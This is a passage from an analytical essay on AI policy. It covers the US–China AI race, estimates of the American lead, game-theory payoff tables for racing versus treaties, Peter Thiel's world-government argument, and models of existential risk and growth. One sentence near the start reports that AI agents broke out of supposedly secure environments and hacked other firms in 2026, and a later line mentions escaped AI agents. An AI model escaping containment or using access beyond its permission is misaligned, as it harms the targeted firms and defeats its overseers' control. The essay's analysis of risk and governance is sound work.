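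Another possibility is that authoritarian rule becomes fixed across the whole world. That would be what Ord calls an unrecoverable dystopia, which is by definition an existential catastrophe. The loyal machines Aschenbrenner describes could make this possible, since past tyrannies have depended on people who could refuse orders and on rulers who died. But any government or company that won the race could use such machines in the same way. An American victory would prevent this outcome only if American courts, elections and laws could restrain whoever controlled the machines.

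The last is that a less careful developer loses control of its AI first. This too would be existential, but it is also the central fear of advocates of caution, and the harm would be the same wherever the AI came from. The case for American speed then depends on American developers being more careful than Chinese ones. There is some evidence that they are. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index gave Anthropic a C+ and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Zhipu AI an F, though it gave companies credit for publishing safety policies, and no company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential disaster. The commentator Parekh (2026) compared fourteen statements on AI risk in the newsletter post *AI* and found that leaders of American labs regularly named loss of control as the main danger, while their Chinese counterparts did not write such essays.

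However, a developer that writes about the danger but races anyway may be no safer than one that has thought about it less. In 2026, AI agents from American companies broke out of supposedly secure environments and hacked into other firms.

### Is there a race, and how large is the lead?

Anyone who argues that a safety rule could cause a permanent defeat has to show that there is a race, that someone can win it decisively, that regulation would make their country lose, and that the loss would last. President Donald Trump treats the first two points as obvious. He told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier*.

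The United States and China compete in AI, but perhaps for different goals. None of the four Chinese statements in Parekh's comparison gave a date for superintelligence, and Parekh concluded that Chinese companies concentrate on releasing products. Asia Times (2026) reported that China had formed AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai that July. Competition for customers and influence has no fixed end. China has also ordered few of the H200 chips that Nvidia is allowed to sell it, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government that expected a short race would presumably buy as many as it could. Bessent thought China was trying to build its own chip industry, which makes more sense for a long contest.

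Estimates of the American lead differ a good deal:

| Source | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress | Chinese models seven months behind on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 |
| Stanford's 2026 AI Index, as reported by Business Today (2026) | Best American model 2.7 percent ahead in March 2026; gap "effectively closed" |
| China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in Chinese state media | About 3 percent in October 2026, the smallest on record |
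| Ben Buchanan, a former White House AI adviser, quoted in The Ringer's *The Biggest Lie in the Jensen Huang Story* (2026) | Eight to ten months in November 2026 |

Part of the disagreement comes from the units. A percentage compares two scores on the same day, while months measure how long the follower takes to reach a level the leader has already passed. A gap of 3 percent matches a gap of seven months only if scores rise by about 3 percent in seven months. If scores rise faster, a 3 percent gap means a shorter lag. Epoch AI and Stanford also disagree about who was ahead, evidently because they used different measures. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, whereas Stanford found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025.

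Even with a single measure, the estimated gap between Chinese and American models depends on the method. The commentator scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that scores rise in jumps as companies release new models, so a Chinese model rarely has exactly the same score as an earlier American one. Comparing it with the next better American model, comparing it with the next worse one, and drawing smooth curves through all the scores each give a different gap. None of these methods can account for unreleased models.

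The trend is uncertain too. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and many of which are Chinese, have lagged the best closed models by only four months on average since January 2026. In late November, however, *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that export controls and a crackdown on copying might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. The safest reading seems to be a lead of four to ten months, which is long enough to matter to a company but too short for the United States to take for granted.

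### Could a few months decide everything?

If AI kept advancing at its recent pace, a country seven months behind would not be helpless. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not turn that monopoly into permanent control.

Recursive self-improvement could change this. If AI made research ten times faster in the leading country, a seven-month lag would equal almost six years of progress at the old pace. The leader might then find ways to disable a rival's missiles or computer networks before the rival could catch up. This is the strongest part of Aschenbrenner's argument, and it is why people who expect rapid progress worry about small leads.

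It depends on several conditions. The follower must fail to steal or copy the new methods, though Aschenbrenner himself thought theft would be easy. Research must not slow down for lack of chips, electricity or time to run experiments. The leader must also turn better software into weapons that work the first time against a nuclear power, and must keep control of the AI that designed them. Faster progress makes that last condition harder to meet, because people have less time to check each system before it builds the next.

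The claim that such a regime would be permanent needs still more support. A regime might survive for a very long time if its police could never desert and its ruler never had to trust a successor. But it would also have to prevent other countries from ever building comparable AI, and nobody has observed anything like that. Military defeat by a more advanced rival has happened many times, whereas global lock-in is speculative, and predictions of it have the same weakness as evidence that Narayanan and Kapoor find in forecasts of extinction by AI.

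### Does slowing down hand China the lead?

Chris Hyams, the former chief executive of the job site Indeed, calls the China argument "a self-serving con". In *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams 2026), Hyams, who sits on the board of a political fund that supports limits on AI, contends that accelerationists turned to the China argument because Andreessen's claim that "delay is murder" was losing them votes. Hyams adds that many of the most vocal advocates of faster AI development profit from it, and that the administration would not have reopened sales of AI chips to China if it really feared a Chinese victory.

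These points may show that some people who use the argument don't believe it, but China could still be dangerous. Hyams's evidence about the race itself is stronger. Chinese companies own only about 5 percent of the world's AI computing capacity. Much of their progress has come from distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to copy and would probably slow down too.

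The 5 percent figure is based on ownership, so it excludes chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Distillation also helps a follower most while it is behind, and a company that has nearly caught up may make its own discoveries. Still, Hyams's point matters to how long an American lead would last. Suppose the lead is seven months and American companies stop improving their models. The lead would last seven months if Chinese companies kept their full pace, but fourteen if their pace fell by half because they had no new American models to copy.

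A slowdown would use up the American lead more gradually than a stop. If American companies worked at half their former pace and Chinese companies kept to full pace, the lead would last fourteen months. If Chinese companies fell to three-quarters of their former pace, it would last twenty-eight. The slowdown of a year or two that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September 2026 might therefore end before the lead is gone or might use up all of it, depending on how much Chinese progress relies on American models. Nobody has measured that reliance well, so Trump's worry about a unilateral slowdown is reasonable.

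The claim about China is much less reasonable as an objection to rules that don't slow development. The paperwork that SB 53 requires takes a few employees' time and no computing power from research. SB 1047 would have cost companies more, but mostly for audits and tests, unless they wanted to release a model that the bill banned. China has regulated AI closely since 2021, with rules to protect children and control deepfakes, as Hyams notes, and its companies gained ground during those years. Its example shows that a country can regulate AI heavily and still compete, but not that every kind of regulation is harmless, because Chinese rules deal more with content than with dangerous capabilities.

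### When racing is rational

Even if both countries would be better off going slowly, each may have reason to race, as in this made-up example. Loss of control ruins both countries and is worth 0 to each. Winning the race is worth 100 to the winner, losing it is worth 20 to the loser, and sharing the lead is worth 80 to each. The chance of losing control is 5 percent if both go slowly, 20 percent if one races, and 40 percent if both do.

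If both race, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, for an average of 60. The chance that AI stays under control is 60 percent, so the expected payoff for each is 0.6 × 60 = 36. The other results are calculated the same way.

| | China goes slowly | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US goes slowly** | US 76, China 76 | US 16, China 80 |
| **US races** | US 80, China 16 | US 36, China 36 |

If China goes slowly, the United States gets 80 by racing and 76 by going slowly. If China races, the United States gets 36 by racing and 16 by going slowly. Racing is better in both cases, and China faces the same choice, so both race and get 36 each, when each could have had 76 if both had gone slowly. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and it explains how a leader can sincerely fear AI and still refuse to slow down alone. John Strand, a security consultant, told TechRadar that slowing down only works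 for someone who believes "the other guy" will do it too.

An agreement that each side could verify would solve the problem. If either country would go back to racing after catching the other cheating, a cheater would get 80 if it escaped detection and 36 if it did not. Cheating would therefore be worse than complying if the chance of detection were above about 9 percent. A country that thought racing alone was no riskier than going slowly would value successful cheating at 95, so deterring it would require a chance of detection above 32 percent. Inspection could be imperfect, but it would have to be more reliable if the countries underestimated the danger.

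The answer would change if racing alone carried more than a 24 percent chance of losing control. Each country would then prefer to go slowly as long as the other did, and would need only reassurance that the other was doing so. If defeat were as bad as extinction, with a value of 0, the case for racing against a racing rival would be stronger, because going slowly would be worth 0 and racing 30. But a verified agreement would still be worth 76, so anyone who says that defeat by China would be an existential catastrophe has more reason than most to want a treaty that works.

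A country confident of winning has less reason to sign an agreement. If the United States had a 90 percent chance of winning a race, the race would be worth about 55 to it, still less than the 76 from an agreement. It should then prefer the race only if it thinks the chance of losing control of AI during the race is below about 17 percent. The dispute over China therefore depends on the dispute over how dangerous AI is.

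"Racing to the Precipice", by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents a more elaborate model in which competing teams choose how much safety to give up for speed. The danger rises with the number of teams and with their hostility to each other. It also rises when teams know more about each other's progress, because a team that knows it is slightly behind will take greater risks to catch up. Monthly headlines about the gap between the US and China may therefore add to the danger.

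### Speed, chips, sabotage or a treaty

People who agree that the race with China matters have drawn very different conclusions about what follows. Trump and the AI Action Plan favor speed with few restrictions, which makes sense if the danger from AI is low and the United States could easily lose its lead.

Export controls lengthen the American lead by slowing China. They appeal both to accelerationists who want to win and to advocates of caution such as Amodei, who would use the extra months for safety work. But the controls are hard to enforce. According to Buchanan, the best Chinese models all depended on American chips that companies had smuggled in, reached by remote access or bought with the administration's permission. In November 2026, the Commerce Department extended its controls to remote access (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American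 Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). Foreign data centers that serve companies from China and several other countries now have to identify who uses their chips (Tang, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). Exporters also need additional licenses to sell to five countries where the risk of diversion is high, including Malaysia and Singapore.

The United States still allows licensed sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip. Supporters argue that these sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology. But selling chips to a rival would be reckless if a few months' lead could decide the future of the world, and the policy fits better with an ordinary commercial rivalry.

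Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed deterrence in "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025). They reasoned that no nuclear power would let a rival gain a decisive advantage. It would sabotage the rival's project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centers. Each country would know this and hold back. The three men call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Like the threat of detection, the threat of sabotage makes a lone racer in the payoff table less likely to get the payoff of 80.

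If they are right, no country can win the race quickly and decisively, because trying to would provoke an attack. But a software breakthrough inside an ordinary data center may be harder to recognize than a missile launch. A government could wait for certainty and act too late, or act on a false alarm and start a war. Deterrence would work much better if the two sides could inspect each other's projects, and those inspections would give them most of what a treaty needs.

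Hyams prefers international cooperation and points to the control of nuclear technology after the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. That history is less encouraging than Hyams suggests, because the United States and the Soviet Union raced for many years before they accepted limits, though they did so while still enemies. The United States responded to the Soviet test by developing the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, and the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came only in 1968.

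### Beijing's reaction and the September 2026 summit

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the United States to lift its export controls. The talks achieved little. Two years later, Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Beijing and agreed to start a new dialogue. Brookings (2026) reports that Bessent linked this dialogue to keeping powerful models away from nonstate actors.

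Amodei published his proposal for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi was due in Washington. He called for shared restraint but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the world. According to TechRadar, Beijing dismissed the American calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from a "Cold War playbook", and Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt the global governance of AI.

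Chinese officials can react that way and still consider AI dangerous. In the same month, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, argued that AI threatened the Communist Party's rule and called for more control over it. Fear of losing power gives the party its own reason to restrain AI, although the danger it fears is political. Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University, had called for practical cooperation alongside competition in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao 2026). Another Chinese expert, whose views the newsletter aisafetychina summarized, wanted the countries to exchange incident reports and methods of testing models. She also warned that China would not accept rules written by the United States alone.

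The summit produced a modest agreement to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", so an American official who now uses that term may mean any AI. Xi said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that it could threaten humanity, according to Naharnet's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026).

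An incident channel could stop one country from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack. It does little to ease the race, because neither side has to slow down or show the other what it is building.

The leaders went slightly further when they met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said they both wanted at least "minimum guardrails" for AI but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned on the same trip that regulation could hamper innovation. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute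 over chips remained open and that the leaders expected to meet once more in December.

The Carnegie Endowment argues that the United States should refuse the obvious trade of American chips for Chinese safety commitments, as it did in 2024. The payoff table suggests one reason to refuse. China could use the chips immediately, but the United States could not check the commitments, because none of the terms announced so far provides for inspecting data centers.

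## Peter Thiel's claim that fear of catastrophe leads to world government

Many advocates of caution hope for a treaty that would limit AI in every country, with inspectors to enforce the limits. The investor Peter Thiel thinks such controls could lead to a world government that nobody could ever remove. Thiel co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, was the first outside investor in Facebook, and helped launch JD Vance's political career. He presents the argument in the language of biblical prophecy, but it also has a secular version, most of which philosophers and economists had worked out before him.

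### Antichrist, Armageddon and katechon

Thiel made the argument in February 2024 on the economist Tyler Cowen's podcast, *Conversations with Tyler*, and that October in two interviews with Peter Robinson that the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, recorded. In September 2025 he gave four private lectures on it in San Francisco, which the public knows from leaked recordings. He also wrote two essays with Sam Wolfe for *First Things*, a conservative religious journal, "Voyages to the End of the World" in 2025 and "The Pope and the Antichrist" in 2026.

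In the Book of Revelation, Armageddon is the place where kings gather for a final battle. Thiel uses the name for any disaster in which people destroy the world with technology, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Following his friend René Girard, a Stanford literary scholar and religious thinker, he reads the prophecies as a forecast of human violence, not divine punishment.

The Antichrist, in Christian tradition, is a false savior who rules the world shortly before its end. Thiel told Robinson that the Antichrist could be a person, a type or a system. He is concerned with the result, a worldwide totalitarian state. He expects its founder to look like a great humanitarian and philanthropist, perhaps even an effective altruist.

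The katechon, Greek for "that which restrains", comes from Paul's second letter to the Thessalonians, in which an unnamed force holds back the lawless one. Thiel uses the word for whatever postpones the one-world state. His main example is anti-communism from 1949 to 1989. He warned Cowen that a katechon can turn into the thing it restrains, and thinks this began when the victors of the Cold War set out to manage a "new world order". He regards the United States as a natural candidate for both roles. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife notes that Paul never identifies the restraining force, so no one can use the Bible to confirm that Thiel has identified it correctly.

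### From danger to fear to control

Thiel argues that technology creates real dangers, that fear of those dangers builds support for global control, and that global control becomes permanent tyranny and stagnation.

Thiel accepts warnings of catastrophe more readily than many accelerationists do. He told Robinson that "there's some truth to all of them", referring to warnings about nuclear war, bioweapons, environmental damage and AI. He thought the effective altruists were winning Silicon Valley's debate over AI because the technology had many dangerous uses and called for care. He was thinking mainly of autonomous weapons and an arms race with China. He dismissed talk of a godlike intelligence and compared AI's importance to that of the internet in the late 1990s, an estimate that looks low two years later. He wanted to add totalitarian world government to the usual list of existential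 risks. He considered it as large a risk as the technological ones and said that "you can't reverse it".

Thiel came to this claim through fiction. In Vladimir Solovyov's 1900 story of the Antichrist and Robert Hugh Benson's novel *Lord of the World*, from the same decade, a charismatic man takes over the world by giving hypnotic speeches. Thiel calls this a plot hole because neither writer explains why people submit. He thinks the atomic bomb supplied the motive. In his second Hoover Institution interview, he suggested that an Antichrist would come to power "by talking about Armageddon all the time" and then offering safety.

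In *Voyages to the End of the World*, Thiel and Wolfe cite people who concluded from the Second World War that world government was necessary. The politician Wendell Willkie's *One World*, which argued for world government, was a huge bestseller in 1943. A 1946 film called worldwide control of atomic energy a matter of "life or death". The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer agreed that permanent peace was impossible without world government. Thiel and Wolfe also discuss the comic *Watchmen*, in which a billionaire kills millions of New Yorkers in a fake alien invasion and the frightened superpowers form a world government.

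In the third step, Thiel argues that stopping everyone on Earth from building a forbidden AI would require the authorities to "monitor every keystroke everywhere". There would be no freer country to move to, and he compares the result to "East Germany with no escape". Halting dangerous technology would also halt growth. People could then gain only at each other's expense, which would make them nastier and their governments more autocratic. Thiel adds that a world government might still fail to prevent the disaster that justified it, and imagines one under which "somehow the AI still goes mad".

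Each step could happen, but the evidence is weaker for the later ones. Thiel shows that frightened people asked for a world government in the 1940s, though they did not get one. He describes the link from zero growth to tyranny as an intuition. The economist Benjamin Friedman's *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) offers some support for it, arguing that rising incomes tend to make societies more tolerant and democratic. The Great Depression fits this pattern in Germany, where Hitler came to power, but Friedman acknowledged that it does not fit in the United States.

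Thiel also claims that nobody worries about world government, and that people should therefore worry about it more than about anything else. His evidence is that anyone can mention Armageddon in polite company, while talk of the Antichrist makes people ask "what planet are you from?" But even if neglect makes extra work on a sufficiently large danger more useful, it doesn't make the danger more probable.

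It is also doubtful that the danger of permanent tyranny is neglected. The word "Antichrist" may be taboo, but permanent tyranny is a standard topic in writing on existential risk, including Bostrom's and Ord's. The theologian Farrow (2026), in *Corrupting the Katechon*, also says Thiel is wrong to claim that nobody else is discussing the Antichrist. Even so, Reason's *I Listened to Over 7 Hours of Peter Thiel's Leaked Antichrist Lectures* quotes Thiel calling Bostrom, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the climate activist Greta Thunberg "legionnaires of the Antichrist" who want world government to stop science.

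Thiel's remedy is a narrow path between the two disasters. He prefers the question "Antichrist or Armageddon?" to the 1946 film's "One world or none" because both of his options sound bad, which pushes people to look for a third. In the essay with Wolfe, the Christian answers "Neither" and prays for new miracles and new technologies. Thiel told his San Francisco audience that he had no "systematic formula". The closest he came to a policy was telling Robinson that people who don't believe in free trade should negotiate trade treaties, because they would fight over the details. The same advice would work for AI, and a limited treaty negotiated by people who distrust world government might be the sort of narrow path he wants.

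### Caplan on permanent totalitarianism

The economist Bryan Caplan made a secular version of the argument in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter in the 2008 collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He asked why the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century didn't last. Nazi Germany lost a war, and the Soviet Union and China changed from within after Stalin and Mao died and less committed leaders took over. Richer and freer countries also weakened these regimes by showing their subjects and officials that another way of life was possible.

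A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies to defeat it and no freer neighbors to embarrass it. Technology might solve its problem of succession too, if a ruler could live much longer or screen successors for loyalty. Caplan guessed at the chance that such a government would arise within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more:

| Assumption | Caplan's probability |
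|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to choose | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

Caplan admitted that these figures involve guesswork, and they have the same weakness as guesses about extinction by AI. But they help to show how much the danger depends on the number of countries, since he put the risk 250 times higher with one country than with as many as there are now. So far the world has moved away from having one country, as the United Nations has grown from 51 members in 1945 to 193.

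Caplan's unconditional figure is also much lower than Thiel's comparison requires. Spread evenly, 5 percent over a thousand years is about half a percent per century, while Ord put the risk from AI at 10 percent over the next century. To rank the risk of world tyranny as high as the risk from AI, a reader would have to think Caplan far too optimistic or Ord far too pessimistic. But Caplan wrote before modern AI made it easier to analyze everyone's messages, so his guess may well be too low now.

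He ended the chapter with the scenario that Thiel described sixteen years later, in which exaggerated fears of doomsday become the reason for a world government that turns out to be the real catastrophe.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom considered much the same choice in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far people have drawn white balls, which are helpful technologies, and gray ones, which do both good and harm. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that discovers it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if physics had allowed anyone to make an atomic bomb at home from common materials. Most people would never have used one, but a few angry people in every million would have been enough to destroy the world's cities.

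The hypothesis is that continued progress will eventually produce such a technology, which will almost certainly devastate civilization unless the world first leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this phrase for a world in which police cannot reliably stop crimes before they happen, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that somebody will always be willing to do terrible harm.

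Bostrom considers four remedies: restricting technologies, narrowing the range of human motives, policing that prevents nearly all attacks, and effective global governance. To show what such policing might involve, he imagines a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones while software and officials monitor for dangerous activity. Thiel told Cowen that Bostrom's proposals sounded "at least as scary as the AI".

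Thiel treats Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" as a program for stopping AI, although its leading example is a homemade bomb. Bostrom wrote that the hypothesis, if true, would be a reason for surveillance and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how probable the hypothesis is. He also warned that these measures could help despots and leave the world with a single order whose failure would affect everyone. Thiel objects in particular to the idea of suppressing diverse opinions. Bostrom doubted that changing people's motives would help much by itself, since even a few remaining attackers could use a black-ball technology.

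The two men disagree mainly about whether people could ever need a global surveillance state, and less about what it would be like. The answer depends on how easy mass destruction becomes. Governments can watch a limited number of sites and leave everyone else alone if it requires a large factory or data center. But if anyone can do it at home, Thiel's narrow path may not exist, and he doesn't explain what he would do then.

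A rough calculation shows when Thiel's fear would be justified. Suppose that technology carries a 10 percent risk of destroying civilization, that a world government would lower this to 2 percent, and that permanent tyranny would be as bad as destruction. If a world government had a 25 percent chance of becoming a permanent tyranny, as Caplan guessed, the total risk of destruction or tyranny would rise from 10 percent to about 26 percent. The world government would be worth having only if its chance of becoming a tyranny were below about 8 percent.

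But if a limited treaty lowered the risk only from 10 to 6 percent and left every country independent, the total would be about 6.1 percent, using Caplan's figure of 0.1 percent for a world in which the number of countries doesn't fall. On these numbers, Thiel is right to reject a world state but wrong to treat every international control as a step toward one, unless limited treaties are very likely to grow into one.

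### Stagnation during a dangerous period

Thiel told Robinson that dangerous technologies exist but that "it's even more dangerous not to do them", because a society without growth would end badly. The philosopher William MacAskill gives another reason to fear stagnation in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He compares humanity to a climber on a sheer cliff without a rope, for whom stopping halfway is no safer than going on, because the climber will tire and fall. A civilization that can build engineered plagues but not reliable defenses against them would be exposed for as long as it stayed at that level. If the risk of extinction were 0.1 percent a year, the total risk would be about 1 percent over a ten-year pause and 63 percent over a thousand years of stagnation.

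So stagnation can be an existential danger even if it is temporary and involves no tyrant. MacAskill expects it to come mostly because each new discovery takes more research than the last and falling birth rates will eventually reduce the number of researchers. Thiel makes a similar observation about research, estimating that there are about a hundred times as many people with doctorates as there were a century ago. If science is advancing only as fast as it did then, the average doctorate holder is 99 percent less productive.

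Thiel's preferred explanation for the slowdown is that people became afraid of what science could do. But he conceded that if technology had kept the pace people expected in the 1960s, "we might not even be sitting here", because the world might have destroyed itself. That is a reason to think the fear did some good. It also means that Thiel can't treat faster progress as the safe choice in general and has to show that it would be safer now.

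### When faster growth lowers total risk

Before Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote "Situational Awareness", he developed a model of this problem, which he later extended with the economist Philip Trammell in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024). In the model, A is the level of technology and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep after giving up the rest for safety. Each person therefore consumes Ax. The hazard rate δ, which is the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe, is

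δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

The constant δ̄ sets the overall scale of the danger. With a higher α, technology adds danger faster, and with a higher β, giving up consumption reduces the danger more.

Better technology can make people both richer and safer. When α = 1 and β = 2, making technology eight times as powerful also makes the hazard eight times as high if people make no new sacrifice for safety. If they instead consume only a quarter of what they could, they still consume twice as much as before, and the hazard falls to 8 × (1/4)² = 1/2 of its old level.

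Whether they would choose this depends on γ, which, as in Charles Jones's models, measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When γ is above 1, people who are already rich gain little from becoming richer but have a great deal to lose by dying, so they will pay more for safety. Under the best policy, the hazard in the long run is proportional to

A^(−(β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1))

With γ = 2 and the values above, the exponent is −1/3, so the best policy is the one just described. The hazard may rise at first, while people are poor and care more about consumption, and then fall as they grow rich. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some find a similar one in pollution.

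The total risk depends on both how high the hazard is and how long it lasts. If a dangerous period has a hazard of 0.2 percent a year and lasts 200 years, the chance of catastrophe is 33 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 100 years and the chance falls to 18 percent. If technology stops halfway, the hazard never ends and catastrophe eventually becomes certain. This is the best argument for growth as a safety measure, and unlike the argument about deaths from delay, it gives full weight to future generations.

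The result reverses under several assumptions. If α is greater than β, technology adds danger faster than sacrifice can remove it, so the hazard keeps rising as technology improves. If γ is 1 or less, growing richer doesn't make people careful enough, and the hazard never falls fast enough for long-term survival. Speed can also cause danger directly, because people have less time to test each invention before the next one arrives. Aschenbrenner and Trammell consider this kind of risk too, and conclude that the safest rate of growth is usually above zero and may be high.

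A made-up example shows how much depends on the last assumption. Suppose that the danger of living with existing technology adds up to 0.4 over the whole period at today's speed, as in the 200-year case, and shrinks as the period gets shorter. Suppose that the danger from rapid change adds up to 0.1 at today's speed and grows in proportion to the speed. The chance of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−total):

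| Speed of progress | Danger from existing technology | Danger from rapid change | Total | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of today's | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 57% |
| Today's | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Twice today's | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 33% |
| Four times today's | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 39% |
| Ten times today's | 0.04 | 1.00 | 1.04 | 65% |

Doubling the speed of progress helps, but increasing it tenfold is worse than halving it. If AI speeds up progress as much as Aschenbrenner later predicted, the world may soon reach a speed at which his own model no longer favors acceleration.

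Accelerationists who cite the model also have to accept its implication that faster growth shortens the dangerous period only if safety policy keeps up. In the model, the hazard falls because a planner makes society give up a growing share of its possible consumption for safety. Without that sacrifice, the hazard rises with every improvement in technology, and faster growth only brings the disaster sooner. In the real world, much of the sacrifice would have to come through regulation, and regulators usually act after a new technology has appeared.

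The model also represents technology as a single level, so better vaccines and more dangerous AI count as the same kind of progress. Someone who accepts its logic could still want to slow frontier AI while speeding up defenses against pandemics and cyberattacks.

### Why treaties have not led to a world state

Thiel's best historical example of such fear is the campaign for "one world or none", but its outcome counts against his claim. In June 1946, the United States proposed an international authority to control the most dangerous atomic activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, and both countries built huge nuclear arsenals. Later agreements limited nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons, and inspectors visit chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but none of these agreements produced anything close to a world government. Arms control has more often been too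 weak than too strong, and countries have left such treaties without much difficulty. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and the United States left its treaty with Russia on intermediate-range missiles in 2019.

Thiel could answer that controlling AI would take much more surveillance than controlling uranium. Training a frontier model still requires large data centers, which inspectors could find and watch without reading anyone's keystrokes. But as chips and methods improve, a given level of ability will need less hardware, and a permanent ban would have to cover smaller and smaller computers. Thiel therefore has more reason to worry about the treaty that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose, which would limit chips and threaten force against violators, than about a rule on sharing incident reports.

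Cowen raised a different objection, that a collapse into disorder was much more likely than a world state. He found it hard to imagine China taking over India, or any single power ruling the Middle East. Thiel replied that he would once have agreed, but that the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the Patriot Act and "incredible tracking of money flows" rather than the chaotic worldwide terrorism one might have expected. Reason reports that in his third San Francisco lecture he described "tax treaties, financial surveillance, and sanctions architecture" as parts of an "Antichrist-like system".

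The financial system is a better example than the 1946 film because it shows how control can grow through many small agreements without anyone founding a world government. In a 2025 interview with Ross Douthat, Thiel added that American regulators of drugs and nuclear reactors already set the rules for much of the world, since other countries defer to them. But according to The Nerd Reich's *Peter Thiel says Antichrist ‘Wants a Nobel Peace Prize.‘*, a hostile commentary with long extracts from the transcripts, Thiel noted in the lectures that almost every country except the United States follows a common standard for reporting people's assets. Because its most powerful member can ignore it, the financial system is far from an inescapable world state.

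### AI as an instrument of tyranny

In his opening lecture, Thiel claimed that the Antichrist would once have been a mad scientist but is now "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", according to Gizmodo. But he had earlier told Cowen he feared that AI may concentrate power, because the largest companies gain so much from their size. If cryptocurrency is libertarian, he asked, "why can't we say that AI is communist?" Aschenbrenner's loyal machines would concentrate power further. Caplan likewise expected better surveillance to make totalitarian rule more stable.

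Stopping AI could lead to world tyranny because fear gives officials the authority to watch everyone, but building AI could also lead to it by giving a ruler the means to do so cheaply. Unregulated AI development reduces the first danger but increases the second. Anyone who fears permanent tyranny as much as Thiel does therefore has good reason to support rules on government surveillance and on who may control the most powerful AI systems.

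Douthat suggested to Thiel that an Antichrist could use the surveillance technology that Palantir sells. Thiel partly concedes the point in the transcripts, where he says that companies such as PayPal and Palantir try to offer alternatives and "get partially co-opted". This admission weakens his picture of technologists as the people who resist the one-world state.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, argues that Thiel's Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate him. Palantir and the AI companies in Thiel's network would benefit from weak oversight, and in his theology he condemns the institutions that might provide it. Lichtenberg accepts that Thiel may be sincere. But Thiel's theology matches his business interests less closely than Lichtenberg suggests, because a consistent opponent of global surveillance would want tight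 limits on Palantir. Gizmodo also notes that Thiel once gave money to the work of Yudkowsky, whom he now attacks.

Lichtenberg's stronger criticism is that nobody can discuss a particular rule in good faith with AI regulators who are said to be serving the Antichrist, even unknowingly. Thiel would say that the religious language opens up debate by making people look for a third option. In practice, though, calling people "legionnaires" treats a proposal to test AI models and a proposal for a world police force as parts of one project.

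But Lichtenberg overstates what the second essay contains. He says it describes an Antichrist who uses the risks of AI and climate change to justify sweeping regulation. Thiel and Wolfe do list AI in the essay among the dangers that young people fear, but they don't discuss regulating it. The essay is mostly about Pope Benedict XVI, who they argue believed he was living in the end times. In their reading, Benedict suspected that the Antichrist was the theologian Hans Küng, who sought world peace through an ethic shared by all religions. They connect Küng's project to the Antichrist through the phrase "peace and safety".

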